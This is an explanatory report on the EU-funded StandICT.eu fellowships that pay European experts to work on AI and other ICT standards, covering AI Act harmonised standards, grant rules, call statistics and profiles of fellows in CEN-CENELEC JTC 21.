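# StandICT.eu fellowships for European experts in AI standardisation, 2023–2026

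## Why the EU pays experts to write standards, and how a fellowship works

StandICT.eu is a series of EU-funded projects that pay individual European experts to help write technical standards for information and communication technology (ICT). A technical standard is a specification, agreed by a committee of specialists, for how a product should behave or how its maker should design, test and document it. The committees belong to standards development organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its European counterpart, CEN. StandICT.eu's grants, which it calls fellowships, go to people who already sit on such a committee or want to join one. Each fellowship pays up to €10,000 for working time, travel and fees.

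About forty topics qualify for fellowships, from cybersecurity to the preservation of digital cinema. Artificial intelligence took the largest share of the call that closed in April 2026, according to StandICT.eu's *Open Call 2* page. The call's announcement pointed applicants to the EU's AI Act in particular.

### What a harmonised standard does

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and let people oversee the system. The Act deliberately leaves most of the methods open. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the European Commission traced this practice to 1985, when EU product laws began to set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards.

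A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested in support of a particular law. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering, to write the standards. When they finish one, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The standard then carries a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume a system built to the standard meets the law and bear the burden of proof if they think otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page, so a provider that follows a standard on logging gets no presumption of conformity on data quality. Providers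 can prove compliance another way, but they then have to build the whole case themselves.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced a first request of May 2023, lists ten areas for CEN and CENELEC to cover:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
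- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management by providers, including monitoring after a system is on the market
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking a system against the Act

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint technical committee that the two organisations set up in June 2021, drafts the standards, and its work has run late. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and advise on the law, but do not draft. CEN-CENELEC consists of 34 national standards bodies, according to Euronews (2025). To join JTC 21, an expert must apply through the body in their own country.

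### Who can afford to take part

Standards committees do not usually pay their members. The costs that StandICT.eu agrees to cover indicate what membership involves: days of work, travel, registration fees and sometimes a subscription to the standards organisation itself. Without a grant, the expert or the expert's employer bears these costs. A large company with a stake in the text can treat committee work as part of an engineer's job, but a self-employed consultant gives up days that a client would have paid for, and a small charity may have nobody to send. Committees are therefore likely to fill up with people whose employers pay for their time.

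The evidence that this has happened in JTC 21 is weaker than the argument for it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The complaint is about who takes part and does not establish that cost keeps others away. The imbalance is also hard to check from outside. When the group asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations, the department in charge answered that it held no documents showing them.

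The Commission does act as though participation needs help. Its request obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every three months on, among other things, how they have brought in smaller companies and societal groups. It also funds the standards organisations directly, in part so that they can hire experts where a committee lacks expertise or breadth. And its brief for the current StandICT.eu project, CORDIS's *Facilitate the engagement in global ICT standardisation development (CSA)*, asks for support "especially" for specialists from small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), academia and societal groups. (CORDIS is the EU's public database of research projects.)

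The other motive is influence abroad, which comes first in the brief. The brief opens with the EU's "leading position in global standards-setting", and its examples of target organisations include ISO, the International Telecommunication Union and the web consortium W3C, but not CEN or CENELEC. *European standards for industrial competitiveness*, a set of European Commission slides on a draft of the same topic, listed American and Chinese national standards strategies as background and ruled out spending most of the money on work "at European level only". Work in CEN and CENELEC counted if it had international impact.

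This made JTC 21 an awkward fit. StandICT.eu's *FAQs* for the previous project warned that evaluators would normally reject applications for work in European or national standards bodies, unless the applicant showed a link to a broader international effort. Such a link is not hard to find in AI, because CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full as a European one. But ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, has goals and definitions that do not match the AI Act's, so the Commission asked for a new European standard on quality management. An expert who worked only at ISO would not have worked on that standard. In 2026, however, StandICT.eu named contributions to JTC 21 as a particular focus of its spring call.

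### The editions and the people who run them

The project has had four editions, each with its own EU grant. The years in their names are not a reliable guide to when they ran. The first, StandICT.eu, ran in 2018 and 2019. "StandICT.eu 2023" ran from 2020 to 2023 and held ten open calls, the fixed periods in which experts may apply. "StandICT.eu 2026" began in 2023, held nine calls and closed on 31 December 2025. "StandICT.eu 2029" started in October 2025 with a meeting in Pisa; it plans six calls and should end in September 2028. Each edition restarts the numbering of its calls, so "Open Call 2" is ambiguous without the edition's name.

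The EU pays for the fellowships from its research budget. Horizon 2020, the programme for 2014 to 2020, funded StandICT.eu 2023, and its successor, Horizon Europe, has funded the two editions since. Under what the EU calls cascade funding, it gives the grant to a consortium, which passes much of it on to individuals in small sums.

Trust-IT, a small company in Pisa, manages the calls and the online grants platform, and Dublin City University handles the payments. Those two and Australo, a Spanish marketing firm, made up the consortium of StandICT.eu 2023, according to CORDIS's *Reinforcing European presence in the international standardisation landscape*. Three more partners joined for StandICT.eu 2026: OpenForum Europe, which works on open technology policy; the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms; and Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute. A seventh,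 the Italian company COMMpla, appears in CORDIS's *Steps to unify Europe's digital future*, the entry for the 2029 edition.

### Applying

StandICT.eu's *Guidelines for Applicants to Fellowship* (2024) gives the fullest account of the rules. The consortium issued it in June 2024 for the remaining calls of StandICT.eu 2026.

Applicants must be individuals who live in an EU member state or in a country associated with Horizon Europe (a non-member, such as Norway, that has joined the research programme by agreement). Under the FAQs, Swiss residents were eligible only for work that started in 2025, and any grant to a UK resident depended on the UK's association with the programme. British experts were among the fellows of the 2026 calls. Employees of companies, universities, public bodies and charities may apply. Several colleagues may apply at once, but each can claim only for their own work.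 Nobody may claim for an activity that another source already funds.

The guidelines welcome beginners and offer them a more experienced fellow as a mentor. But they also require every eligible proposal to "clearly demonstrate" expertise in standardisation, which a beginner may not have.

Applicants choose between three kinds of grant. A long-term grant pays up to €10,000 for up to six months of work on a standard in progress, whether as chair, convenor (the person who chairs a working group), rapporteur or ordinary member. A short-term grant pays up to €5,000 over three months, for instance for comments on a draft. A "one-shot" grant pays up to €3,000 for attending a single workshop or event. The FAQs give a ceiling of €7,000 for short-term grants, but the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Open Call for Experts in ICT Standardisation* also gave €5,000 for the edition's last call in 2025.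 By StandICT.eu's count, 288 of the 342 fellowships in that edition were long-term.

One person may hold several fellowships in succession, up to a total of €60,000 per edition, a limit set by the EU's financial rules on passing grants to third parties. An expert who wants to continue earlier work must show what that work achieved and what will be new. Under the guidelines, evaluators may penalise an application copied from an earlier one, even if the earlier one succeeded.

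Each call stays open for 60 days, and the evaluation takes about 35 more. The fellowship can start as early as the day the applicant opens the form on the platform. Someone who starts on the first day of a call could therefore work for about 95 days before hearing the result, which is more than half of a long-term fellowship and all of a short-term one. The rule is useful when a committee meets before the grant decision. It also means that some of the money can go to work that an expert began, or even finished, without knowing whether they would be paid.

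### How evaluators score a proposal

The consortium first checks that applications are eligible. Three evaluators from an external pool then score each proposal independently and agree on a result, which a fourth checks for quality. Under StandICT.eu's *Open Call for External Pool of Evaluators* for the 2029 edition, evaluators cannot apply for fellowships, must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and receive €450 a day. Applicants receive the evaluators' report and can complain about the procedure but not the scientific judgement.

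The evaluators give marks from 1 to 10 on four criteria: soundness and expected impact on standardisation (30%), technical excellence and relevance (30%), the applicant's experience and qualifications (20%), and the economics of the proposal (20%). Suppose one of them awards 8, 9, 7 and 6 in that order. The score is

0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.4 + 2.7 + 1.4 + 1.2 = 7.7.

The platform then averages the three evaluators' scores and ranks the proposals. If the other two evaluators give 7.1 and 8.0, the final score is 7.6. Proposals receive funding in rank order until the call's budget runs out. If two proposals tie, the one submitted first ranks higher.

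A final score of 7.7 would have won a grant in both the first and second calls of StandICT.eu 2029, if that edition used the same weights. The cut-off was 7.29 in the first call, according to StandICT.eu's *Open Call 1* page, and 7.04 in the second. The average funded proposal scored higher, at 8.2 and 7.8 respectively. A beginner who got 3 for experience instead of 7, with the other marks unchanged, would score 6.9 and miss the cut-off in both calls.

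The criteria include neither financial need nor the size of the applicant's employer. Experts whose company already pays for their time can also apply. According to the FAQs, they leave working days out of the claim and report the hours and what the company paid for them, and the grant can then cover travel and fees. People without a paying employer get no advantage in the marking, so any help the scheme gives them comes from attracting their applications.

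### What the money buys, and when it arrives

A fellowship can cover the expert's own work, travel, event registration and membership of a standards organisation. The guidelines cap pay for work at €450 a day. At that rate, the largest fellowship, €10,000 over six months, pays for at most 22 full days, or roughly one working day in six. If travel and fees take €900, the rest pays for 20 days. Someone who reached the €60,000 limit and spent it all on working time would have 133 paid days in a three-year edition. These sums are before tax, and fellows pay any tax due in their home country.

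The fellowship helps pay for committee work but is far from a salary. A consultant who usually charges well above €450 a day may lose income even on the paid days.

The grant is a lump sum, so fellows report on their results instead of submitting timesheets and invoices. Long-term fellows file an interim report after three months, covering the committees involved, the number of meetings attended and progress against the work plan, and a final report after six months. Holders of the smaller grants file only the final report. In it, fellows describe what they contributed to new or revised standards and what their work did for small companies and for society. The StandICT.eu team reviews and validates the reports, so it relies largely on fellows' own accounts to check that the work happened.

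Dublin City University normally pays at the end, after that validation. Processing takes two to five weeks, and the transfer another five to seven working days. A fellow can ask for part of the money earlier, but the request must be tied to a milestone, such as the interim report, and include evidence, such as proof of travel costs. Waiting seven or eight months from the start of the work to be paid is harder for a freelancer who has already bought plane tickets than for someone with a salary, and freelancers are among the people this kind of scheme is meant to help.

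In return, fellows must acknowledge the EU's funding in any publication that comes directly from the work. StandICT.eu publishes a profile of each fellow and a report on each call.

### What changed in StandICT.eu 2029

The current edition keeps the basic design and alters the terms, which StandICT.eu's *Open Calls fellowship programme* page sets out.

| | StandICT.eu 2026 | StandICT.eu 2029 |
|---|---|---|
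| Long-term grant | up to €10,000 for six months | up to €10,000 for nine months |
| Short-term grant | up to €5,000 for three months | up to €5,000 for three months |
| Grant for a single event | up to €3,000 | none |
| Grant for hosting a standards meeting | none | up to €50,000 |
| Limit per person | €60,000 | €50,000 |

The maximum fellowship length has risen from six months to nine, but the maximum grant is still €10,000. A fellow who receives the full amount over nine months gets about €1,100 a month, down from nearly €1,700 over six. Standards take years to develop, though, so a longer grant means experts reapply less often.

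It is less certain that the two calculations above apply to the 2029 fellowships, because the programme page gives neither a daily rate nor weights for them. Evaluators earn €450, which suggests that the rate has not changed. The weights may well be different, because the coordinator announced in *StandICT.eu 2029*, Trust-IT Services' article on the launch, that the evaluation criteria would change to cover inclusiveness.

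Inclusiveness already counts towards the score for the edition's one new kind of grant, a pilot that pays organisations to host technical meetings of international standards bodies in Europe. It is meant to attract meetings that might otherwise take place on another continent, so that academics and small firms can attend more cheaply. Commercial conferences and general assemblies do not qualify. StandICT.eu said before the launch that two evaluators would mark each proposal, with 20% of the score for the meeting's objective and agenda, 35% for expected outcome and impact, 30% for the team, plan and budget, and 15% for inclusiveness and balance. The pilot has about €200,000, enough for four grants at the maximum of €50,000.

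Hosts do have to produce invoices. They receive an advance when they win the grant and the balance after the event, once they have submitted reports and receipts. StandICT.eu's *Standardisation Meetings (SM) Open Call* opened on 12 June 2026 and accepts applications until 30 September 2028, but the paperwork for the final payment is due a month earlier, by the end of August 2028.

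## The open calls and the money awarded, 2023 to 2026

Between May 2023 and April 2026, StandICT.eu ran eleven open calls. They led to 495 fellowships worth €4.26 million, and 115 of these were on AI. Nine of the calls belonged to StandICT.eu 2026 and two to StandICT.eu 2029. An earlier edition, StandICT.eu 2023, was finishing as the period began.

### StandICT.eu 2023

The plan for this edition was to award €3 million in ten calls, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. StandICT.eu reports that it received 693 applications and funded 48.1% of them, or about 333, for roughly €2.9 million. The cut-off score for the first five calls was 7.9 out of 10, according to CORDIS.

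At most three of the ten calls took place in 2023. StandICT.eu's *Call Monitoring Report 4*, dated 31 July 2022, lists funded applications up to call 6 but only submitted ones for call 7, so calls 8, 9 and 10 probably came later. The edition ended in August 2023 and fellows needed some months before then to do their work, so call 10, and perhaps call 9, probably closed in early 2023.

### StandICT.eu 2026

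StandICT.eu 2026 received 961 applications and funded 342 of them, for a total of €2,924,511. This was €489 less than the planned budget of €2,925,000 given on StandICT.eu's *4th Open Call* page. The edition divided the money almost evenly among its calls, at about €325,000 each.

| Call | Open for applications | Applications | Fellowships | Sum awarded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
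| 1 | 9 May – 10 July 2023 | 105 | 35 | €331,766 | €9,500 |
| 2 | 31 July – 2 October 2023 | 83 | 37 | €325,918 | €8,800 |
| 3 | between October 2023 and February 2024 | – | 35 | €322,158 | €9,200 |
| 4 | 12 February – 12 April 2024 | – | 40 | €343,024 | €8,600 |
| 5 | from about June 2024 | – | 37 | €325,544 | €8,800 |
| 6 | between mid-2024 and February 2025 | – | 38 | €322,671 | €8,500 |
| 7 | between mid-2024 and February 2025 | – | 38 | €320,649 | €8,400 |
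| 8 | 10 February – 11 April 2025 | 105 | 40 | €319,390 | €8,000 |
| 9 | 28 May – 27 June 2025 | 119 | 42 | €313,391 | €7,500 |
| All | | 961 | 342 | €2,924,511 | €8,600 |

The sums come from StandICT.eu's overview of the edition. The fellowship numbers, which total 342, come from its reports on the individual calls, including those on call 3 (2024), call 4 (2024), call 5 (2025), call 6 (2025) and call 7. The dates for calls 3, 6 and 7 are estimates based on neighbouring calls. The date for call 5 comes from the guidelines StandICT.eu issued for it in June 2024.

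Applications rose by 38.7% from StandICT.eu 2023 to StandICT.eu 2026 while the budget stayed the same, and the success rate fell from 48.1% to 35.6%. Most of the increase was in rejected applications, which rose from about 360 to 619.

Smaller awards slightly reduced the effect. The average fell from about €9,500 in call 1 to €7,500 in call 9, which funded seven more people than call 1 with €18,000 less. Awards may have shrunk partly because the edition was due to close in December 2025, which left the last fellows less time to work. Call 9 was open for only one month instead of the usual two, but it drew the most applications of the nine calls.

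StandICT.eu's figures are inconsistent in several places. *Following the Fellows*, the project's report on call 1 (Muscella, Marill and colleagues, 2023), puts the sum awarded at €321,000, but the edition's total adds up only if the sum was €331,766. The gap is larger than the maximum grant, so a single late award would not explain it. For call 9, StandICT.eu (2025) gives 120 applications in one place and 119 in another.

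The total of 961 applications also conflicts with StandICT.eu's (2025) description of the 105 applications to call 8 as a record. Even if each of the first seven calls had received 105, the total would fall short of 961, so either the total or the claim of a record is wrong. If the total is right, calls 3 to 7 received roughly 550 applications, or about 110 each. These figures are approximate because the number for call 2 covers only eligible applications. None of these differences is large enough to change the success rate much.

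### StandICT.eu 2029

The current edition has €4.2 million, 44% more than the previous one, and six calls instead of nine, so each call has about twice as much to award.

The first call ran from 17 November 2025 to 16 January 2026 and received 165 applications, more than any call of the previous edition. StandICT.eu awarded 75 fellowships, a success rate of 45%, worth €657,482 in total. Its page on the call also gives a closing date in January 2027, which is a mistake, because monitoring of the fellowships began in March 2026. The second call ran from 23 February to 24 April 2026 and received 143 applications. StandICT.eu awarded 78 fellowships, a success rate of 55%, worth €675,953 in total.

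StandICT.eu awarded €1,333,435 across the two calls, almost exactly a third of €4 million. This suggests that it set aside the €200,000 for hosting standards meetings and divided the rest equally among the six calls. If so, about €2.67 million remained for individual experts after the second call.

Applicants have needed lower marks as the money per call has increased. *Following the Fellows* (Muscella, Marill and colleagues, 2024) reported a cut-off of 7.96 in the second call of 2023, and by the spring of 2026 the cut-off was 7.04. Applications in the first call of 2023, including rejected ones, scored 7.74 on average. That would have been enough for a grant in either of the 2029 edition's first two calls, assuming the evaluators marked in the same way.

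The third call ran from 13 July to 2 October 2026, three weeks longer than usual. Its priority was cybersecurity, particularly the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, according to StandICT.eu's *Open Call 3* page. AI remained an eligible topic. Applicants should have heard by early November on the usual timetable, but StandICT.eu does not appear to have published the result by early December 2026.

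The fourth call is still open, with a deadline of 8 January 2027, according to CDE Universitat de València (2026), the European documentation centre at the University of Valencia. StandICT.eu had planned the call for October to December, so it is running a few weeks late. The last two calls should follow in February and June 2027.

### AI's share of the fellowships

AI was the most common topic in StandICT.eu 2026, with 66 of the 342 fellowships (19%). Cybersecurity was second with 60, and 5G and 6G were third with 17. AI's share was similar in the first call of StandICT.eu 2029, at 15 of 75 fellowships (20%), but rose to 34 of 78 (44%) in the call of February to April 2026.

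| | Fellowships | On AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| StandICT.eu 2026, nine calls | 342 | 66 | 19% |
| StandICT.eu 2029, call 1 | 75 | 15 | 20% |
| StandICT.eu 2029, call 2 | 78 | 34 | 44% |

The spring 2026 call was the one that focused on JTC 21 and high-risk AI. The *StandICT Open Call 2* page on the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website that advertised the call, listed topics that closely match those in the Commission's standardisation request.

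Earlier announcements had emphasised other subjects. The first call of 2023 "highly encouraged" proposals on the metaverse and on digital product passports, which are electronic records of a product's materials and origin. It funded three fellowships on the metaverse and one on product passports. It also funded ten on AI, more than a quarter of its awards, although it had not singled out AI. Nine of these were under "key enablers", one of the five headings that StandICT.eu takes from the Commission's Rolling Plan for ICT Standardisation, and the tenth, on ethical AI, was under "societal challenges".

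The second call of 2023 had the same two priorities and funded 37 fellowships, including three on AI and three on ethical AI. The metaverse, or "virtual worlds", was still a priority in 2025. For call 9, StandICT.eu listed virtual worlds and product passports as priorities, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance listed the metaverse and quantum technology, and neither list included AI.

The page for the fourth call of StandICT.eu 2026 said that evaluators would treat all topics as equally valid, but it also encouraged proposals on two of them. Such encouragement can change who applies even if it does not change how proposals are marked. Experts had submitted AI proposals for years without encouragement, probably because the AI Act was creating work for them. The jump in spring 2026 came when StandICT.eu asked for AI proposals by name, and the timing suggests that the request mattered.

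This is only one call, though, and the committee's work was also urgent at the time. Without the number of AI applications in each call, it is hard to say whether more AI experts applied or a larger share of them succeeded.

The total number of fellowships barely changed between the two calls, so the growth in AI fellowships left fewer for other topics. Blockchain fell from twelve fellowships to four. Smart cities and the circular economy had five each in the first call and none in the second. Cybersecurity, however, rose from ten to fourteen.

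These counts depend on StandICT.eu's sorting of the fellowships, which is not always reliable. For the first call of the 2029 edition, the totals under the five headings add up to 86 instead of 75. The likely cause is "societal challenges", which has a total of 15 but lists only four fellowships. The AI figure is not affected, because the topics under "key enablers" add up correctly.

### An estimate of the AI money

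StandICT.eu publishes the sum awarded in each call but does not break it down by topic in its summaries. A rough estimate is possible if AI fellows received the average award:

| | AI fellowships | Average award | Estimated AI money |
|---|---|---|---|
| StandICT.eu 2026, nine calls | 66 | €8,551 | €564,000 |
| StandICT.eu 2029, call 1 | 15 | €8,766 | €131,000 |
| StandICT.eu 2029, call 2 | 34 | €8,666 | €295,000 |
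| Total | 115 | | €990,000 |

This gives roughly €1 million for 115 fellowships, or 23% of the money awarded in the eleven calls. The true sum is at most €1.15 million, because each fellowship is capped at €10,000. If AI fellows received €7,500 on average, the lowest average of any call, the total would be about €860,000.

€990,000 does not buy much expert time over three years of calls. At the €450 a day that StandICT.eu 2026 allowed, it would pay for 2,200 days, or about ten years of full-time work by one person, if none of it went on travel or fees.

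The estimate covers standards work on AI in any eligible committee, not just JTC 21. The AI-related fellowships of the first 2023 call included one on standards for AI in solar power and one for the secretary of a group on the security of AI at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. Others directly concerned the AI Act, such as one on logging and record keeping.

Even in the spring 2026 call, a good part of the AI work was probably outside European bodies. StandICT.eu reported that 67% of the fellows' activities were in global organisations such as ISO and the International Telecommunication Union. If each fellowship counts once, that is about 52 of the 78, which leaves 26 for European, national and other bodies. On that count, at least eight of the 34 AI fellowships must have been in global organisations. The actual number is likely to be higher, because some of the other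 26 fellowships would have gone to cybersecurity and other topics.

On the other hand, work in JTC 21 is not always labelled as AI. The second call of 2023 funded an expert on bias testing in that committee but listed the fellowship under "societal challenges". It is unclear whether the edition's total of 66 includes the ethical AI fellowships under that heading. The first two calls funded four of these, so leaving them out would lower the estimate by about €35,000.

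### Who received the fellowships

SMEs had the most fellowships in StandICT.eu 2026, with 109, followed by academia with 99 and IT consultancy and development with 85. Together these three groups made up 86% of the total. The number for SMEs was down from 123 in StandICT.eu 2023, while the number for academia was up from 79.

The first two calls of StandICT.eu 2029 look much the same:

| Type of organisation | Call 1 | Call 2 |
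|---|---|---|
| SMEs | 37% | 32% |
| IT consultancy and development | 23% | 23% |
| Academia and research | 21% | 23% |
| Government and public services | 7% | 4% |
| Standards organisations | 5% | 3% |
| Associations | 4% | 1% |
| Large enterprises | 3% | 4% |

The shares for call 2 add up to only 90%, and StandICT.eu does not explain the rest.

Large companies received very few of the fellowships, which fits the Commission's aim of bringing in people whose employers would not otherwise send them. However, the labels do not show a small consultancy's clients, which can include large companies. Societal groups, which the Commission also wanted to reach, are hard to identify in the figures. If they are counted under "associations", they received at most three fellowships in call 1 and one in call 2.

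StandICT.eu and the two *Following the Fellows* reports also give some details about the fellows themselves:

| | May–July 2023 | July–October 2023 | November 2025–January 2026 | February–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | 35 | 37 | 75 | 78 |
| New to StandICT.eu | 30% | 14% | 35% | 49% |
| Women | 17% | – | 25% | 24% |
| Countries | 16 | 12 | 16 | 27 |

Belgium had the most fellows in the first call of 2023. France led both calls of the 2029 edition, with 18 fellowships in the first and 11 in the second. The top three countries in the first of these calls, France, Spain and Germany, had 41 of the 75 fellowships. In the second, the top three were France, the United Kingdom and Spain, with 28 of 78, so the money was spread more widely.

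Women held 22% of the fellowships in StandICT.eu 2026 as a whole, and the share has since risen slightly. The figures cover only successful applicants, so they do not show whether few women applied or whether women's applications succeeded less often.

The share of newcomers has changed most. In the second call of 2023, five of the 37 fellows were new to the programme, compared with about 38 of 78 in the spring 2026 call. The larger calls and lower cut-off left more room for people who had not held a fellowship before, and the focus on AI may have attracted experts who had not previously applied. Newcomers to the programme may still have experience in standards work. In the spring 2026 call, 26% of the fellows chaired or co-chaired a committee or working group, about the same as the 24% in StandICT.eu 2026.

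Because so many fellows return, the programme has paid fewer people than it has awarded fellowships. StandICT.eu (2025) reported a total of over €7 million since 2018 for "more than 900 European experts". The 900 is probably the number of grants rather than people, since the two editions that ended in 2023 and 2025 account for about 675 fellowships, many of them repeat awards.

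## AI experts who were funded and what they worked on

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 writes its standards in working groups (WGs), five of which appear in StandICT.eu's profiles of its fellows. WG 1 advises on strategy, WG 2 handles operational matters such as risk management, WG 3 covers engineering, WG 4 covers foundations and effects on society, and WG 5 covers cybersecurity. StandICT.eu fellows have led at least three of the five. James Davenport convenes WG 3, according to StandICT.eu's *James Davenport* page, and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug convenes WG 5, according to StandICT.eu's *Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug* page. Emilia Tantar, who won a fellowship in the fifth call, leads WG 2, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* list of fellows.

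The nine fellows below range in experience from two of these convenors to a newcomer to standards work. Call numbers without an edition refer to StandICT.eu 2026.

| Fellow | Organisation | Calls | 2029 edition | Role in AI standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug | neurocat | 4, 7, 9 | call 2 | convenor, JTC 21 WG 5 |
| James Davenport | University of Bath | 4, 7, 9 | call 1 | convenor, JTC 21 WG 3 |
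| Lauriane Aufrant | Inria | 2, 4, 6, 9 | call 2 | convenor of an ISO/IEC group; head of the French delegation to JTC 21 |
| Anita Prinzie | Omina Technologies | 4, 5, 7 | yes | contributor |
| Luca Nannini | Piccadilly Labs | 7, 9 | call 1 | editor |
| Aleksandr Tiulkanov | Responsible Innovations | 8 | listed | contributor |
| Sabrina Palme | Palqee Technologies | 5 | – | contributor |
| Jurriaan Parie | Algorithm Audit | 2 | – | newcomer |
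| Christian Grafenauer | DIN Consumer Council | 4 on AI; 2, 7, 9 on other topics | call 1 | consumer representative |

The profiles do not list how much each person received. Aufrant's four fellowships in the 2026 edition were each capped at €10,000, so they could have paid at most €40,000 in total.

The fellows wrote their own profile statements, mostly under the headings "impact on SMEs" and "impact on society". Many of these statements therefore describe the benefits a standard should bring but not the fellow's work on it.

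Most of the work concerned the standards in the next table. The scopes come mainly from StandICT.eu's *CEN/CENELEC* list and its *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* page.

| Standard | What it covers | Fellows mainly concerned |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems | Tiulkanov, Nannini, Aufrant |
| prEN 18228 | a process for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Prinzie, Tiulkanov, Nannini |
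| prEN 18229 | the "trustworthiness framework": logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Prinzie, Nannini |
| prEN 18281 | methods for measuring how well computer vision systems work | Davenport, Aufrant |
| prEN 18282 | protection of high-risk AI systems against attack | Seyerlein-Klug |
| prEN 18283 | detection and reduction of bias | Davenport, Prinzie |
| prEN 18284 | quality and governance of datasets | Davenport |
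| ISO/IEC 23282 | evaluation of systems that process human language | Davenport, Aufrant |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | logging by AI systems | Davenport, probably Palme |

### Running a working group

A convenor plans meetings, steers the group towards agreement and keeps the drafting moving, so much of the work is not visible in the standard. Seyerlein-Klug, who works for the German company neurocat, describes her part as organisation and project support. Much of it is coordination with other bodies that work on related subjects, including JTC 13 (which works on the Cyber Resilience Act), the telecommunications institute ETSI, and two subcommittees of ISO and its electrical counterpart IEC (SC 27 on information security and SC 42 on AI). She also writes that the varied backgrounds of the experts in WG 5 make it very difficult to work efficiently.

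Her group's draft, prEN 18282, deals with attacks specific to AI. An attacker might tamper with the training data or a ready-made component that the developer builds on, craft inputs that make a finished model err, or try to extract confidential information from the model. The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a defence is adequate.

Seyerlein-Klug has had fellowships to work on this text from the beginning. The first, from the call of early 2024, was for proposing the standard as a new project and developing it from a report on gaps. The *Artificial intelligence* entry from DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the project to 5 November 2024 and the published draft to June 2026. By then she had won her fourth fellowship. It supports her work as convenor of the European group drafting the text and her work at DIN, where she leads the cybersecurity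 part of the German group that mirrors WG 5 and organises, collects and discusses German comments on the text.

She writes that the draft offers no simplified route for small firms with high-risk systems, although the group has kept the text as straightforward as it could.

StandICT.eu filed her seventh-call proposal, "Secure Metaverse by using EU harmonized standard for Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence", under accessibility. The title mentions the metaverse, one of StandICT.eu's favoured topics, but her statement is largely about the cybersecurity item in the Commission's AI Act request, the same work as before. Her ninth-call proposal is on the same standard and is filed under cybersecurity.

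Davenport's ninth-call fellowship is also labelled as cybersecurity, so three of the six fellowships these two convenors held in the 2026 edition are not labelled as AI. If StandICT.eu used the same labels for its totals, the edition's AI count is too low, and so is the funding estimate based on it.

Davenport is at the University of Bath. The United Kingdom has left the EU, but its national standards body is still a member of CEN, so a British academic can chair a group that writes standards for an EU law. All his proposal titles mention cybersecurity, and he contributes to ISO/IEC 27090, an international cybersecurity standard that SC 27 is preparing. His work as convenor is much broader. He lists new standards on datasets, bias, computer vision and language processing, and joint work with ISO and IEC on logging and robustness. He also helps manage JTC 21, handles the boundary between WG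 3 and WG 4, and is liaison officer to SC 42.

For the ninth call, Davenport described his group's standard on detecting and mitigating bias as practical. It builds on ISO/IEC work that he had also contributed to. He listed media interviews and conference talks among his activities. His link to small firms is indirect. He has been close to one software company and asks himself how each standard would affect it, and one of his editors is the chief technology officer of an Austrian SME.

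### Finding the gaps between standards

Aufrant, a language-processing researcher at the French national computing institute Inria, has worked on individual standards and on the set as a whole. In Muscella and colleagues' report on the second call, she described uneven coverage. For example, there was a project on bias in systems that classify things or predict numbers, but none for other kinds of AI. There were ways to measure performance for classification and language processing, but not for clustering, in which software sorts data into groups without labelled examples. On her initiative, JTC 21 created a Technical Coherence Forum to look into such gaps and inconsistencies.

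At the time, she convened the joint ISO/IEC group on natural language processing, headed the French delegation to JTC 21, edited its document on language-processing tasks and acted as its liaison to ISO's committee on language and terminology. She was also helping prepare new projects on bias, data quality and computer vision.

Most of the drafting was supposed to be finished by mid-2024, and Aufrant judged that JTC 21 had too few experts to cover what the Commission had asked for. She responded with outreach and onboarding sessions for new members. She also complained that "many of the experts" worked for non-EU companies and promoted non-EU views, and that this made it hard to settle on an EU position. As head of a national delegation she was well placed to observe this, but she gave no numbers, and she was writing for a funding programme and calling for more funding. Corporate Europe Observatory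 made a similar complaint, but neither shows how large the imbalance is.

The most detailed account of an intervention by Aufrant dates from the ninth call and is on StandICT.eu's *Lauriane Aufrant* page. The AI Act lets small companies adapt their quality management to their size, and Aufrant wanted the committee to discuss with the people affected how the standard should reflect this. She raised the point in comments on a ballot, the vote in which national bodies approve or reject a draft, then pressed it when the working group went through the comments. She reports that the discussions took place and were useful, but that too few small firms were taking part in the committee for the discussions to achieve more.

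Her latest fellowship, from spring 2026, is titled "Home stretch for the NLP standards" (NLP stands for natural language processing). It covers the final stages of ISO/IEC 23282 and related documents, including the computer vision standard.

Lauriane Aufrant is head of standardisation at Inria, according to her AI Standards Hub page, so standards work is part of her job. It is unclear from her profile which costs the fellowships covered.

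### Writing and checking the drafts

Nannini, of Piccadilly Labs, gives the most specific account of drafting on StandICT.eu's *OC#1 2029* page, which lists him as a fellow of the first 2029 call. His statements there concern his two earlier fellowships.

In his seventh-call fellowship, Nannini worked on preliminary versions of the Annex ZA documentation for the standards on trustworthiness, quality management and risk management. A harmonised standard needs this annex to show which of its clauses correspond to which legal requirements. Nannini argued that without the documentation, the Commission might be slow to cite the standards in the Official Journal. He also mapped the links between the quality management standard and the others, because a provider will have to use several of them together. He contributed refinements to clauses 6.4 on transparency and 6.5 on human oversight in the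 trustworthiness framework, to bring them closer to Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act.

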